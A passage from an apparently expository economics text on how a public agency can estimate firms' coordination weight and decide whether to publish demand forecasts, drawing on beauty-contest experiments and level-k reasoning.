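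In the linear games with Bayesian receivers, no disclosure rule could change average investment. Here the average shifts because people draw the wrong conclusion from what they see. In games where people do more when they think the others are more sophisticated, transparency lowers the average instead. These results come from theory and simulations, so an agency planning an industry dashboard would do well to try it on a small group first and measure both the spread and the average.

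### How to estimate r

An agency can estimate r from a survey. It asks firms what demand they expect before the forecast comes out, asks again afterwards, and then records what they invest. Let b be the share of weight that firms give the forecast when they estimate demand, and g the share they give it when they invest. Rearranging the equilibrium formula gives

r = (g − b) / (g(1 − b))

It is important to measure b rather than assume that firms use the correct b. The next table applies the formula to Baeriswyl and Cornand's averages.

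| True r | Largest public error | r if the agency assumes correct estimates | r if it uses people's own estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | Below 0 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0.88 | 0.36 |
| 0.85 | 5 | Below 0 | 0.54 |
| 0.85 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.85 | 20 | 0.93 | 0.64 |

If we assume the estimates are correct, a poor forecast looks like evidence of strong coordination. The last column is steadier, but every number in it is too low because people don't reason all the way to equilibrium. The formula's results for the Strasbourg data are also too low, at 0.21 when r is 0.5 and 0.48 when r is 0.75.

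The coordination weight may also depend on the disclosure. In *Public information and the concern for coordination*, Boun My, Cornand and Dos Santos Ferreira (2020) let people choose how much to care about coordination. In theory, the mere presence of public information should lead them to care only about coordination, and subjects mostly behaved that way unless their private information was much more precise than the public information. Laboratory players also choose simultaneously, whereas in Hüning and Meub's model, informed receivers rely more on a forecast if they expect the press to spread it later. An estimate of the weight from a quiet period may therefore be too low for a widely reported announcement.

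### What an error in r does to the decision

Suppose the agency wants investment to equal the state, and the firms follow the additive form and have no order books. In equilibrium, the agency should publish if r is below 0.5. If r is 0.4 but the agency believes it is 0.6, it stays silent and loses 1 instead of 0.44. If r is 0.6 but the agency believes it is 0.4, it publishes and loses 2.25 instead of 1. Underestimating r increases the loss more, and people's limited reasoning tends to produce this mistake.

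But if firms continue to reason only a few steps, a prediction based on the true r overstates how strongly they will react. With r = 0.75, a level-1 firm invests what it expects demand to be, a level-2 firm invests 1 + r = 1.75 times as much, and a level-3 firm invests 1 + r + r² = 2.31 times as much. In equilibrium, the multiplier is 4. If the agency reveals the state, its loss is 0 at level 1, 0.56 at level 2, 1.72 at level 3 and 9 in equilibrium, compared with 1 if it stays silent. It should therefore reveal the state if firms stop at level 1 or 2 and stay silent if they go further. The beauty contest experiments don't show which is more likely, because they used the weighted-average form, in which fully informed players have no multiplier to work out.

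For a public announcement, the agency can measure the multiplier directly instead of estimating r. Using past forecasts, it can divide the change in investment by the change in the demand firms expected. If the multiplier is below 2, this agency should publish. It still needs r to decide how many firms to brief privately, because different combinations of r and the weight on the state can produce the same multiplier. It should also wait for investment to settle before measuring. Firms that stop reasoning early may still react to each other's orders as they see them, so the full multiplier could take several months to appear.
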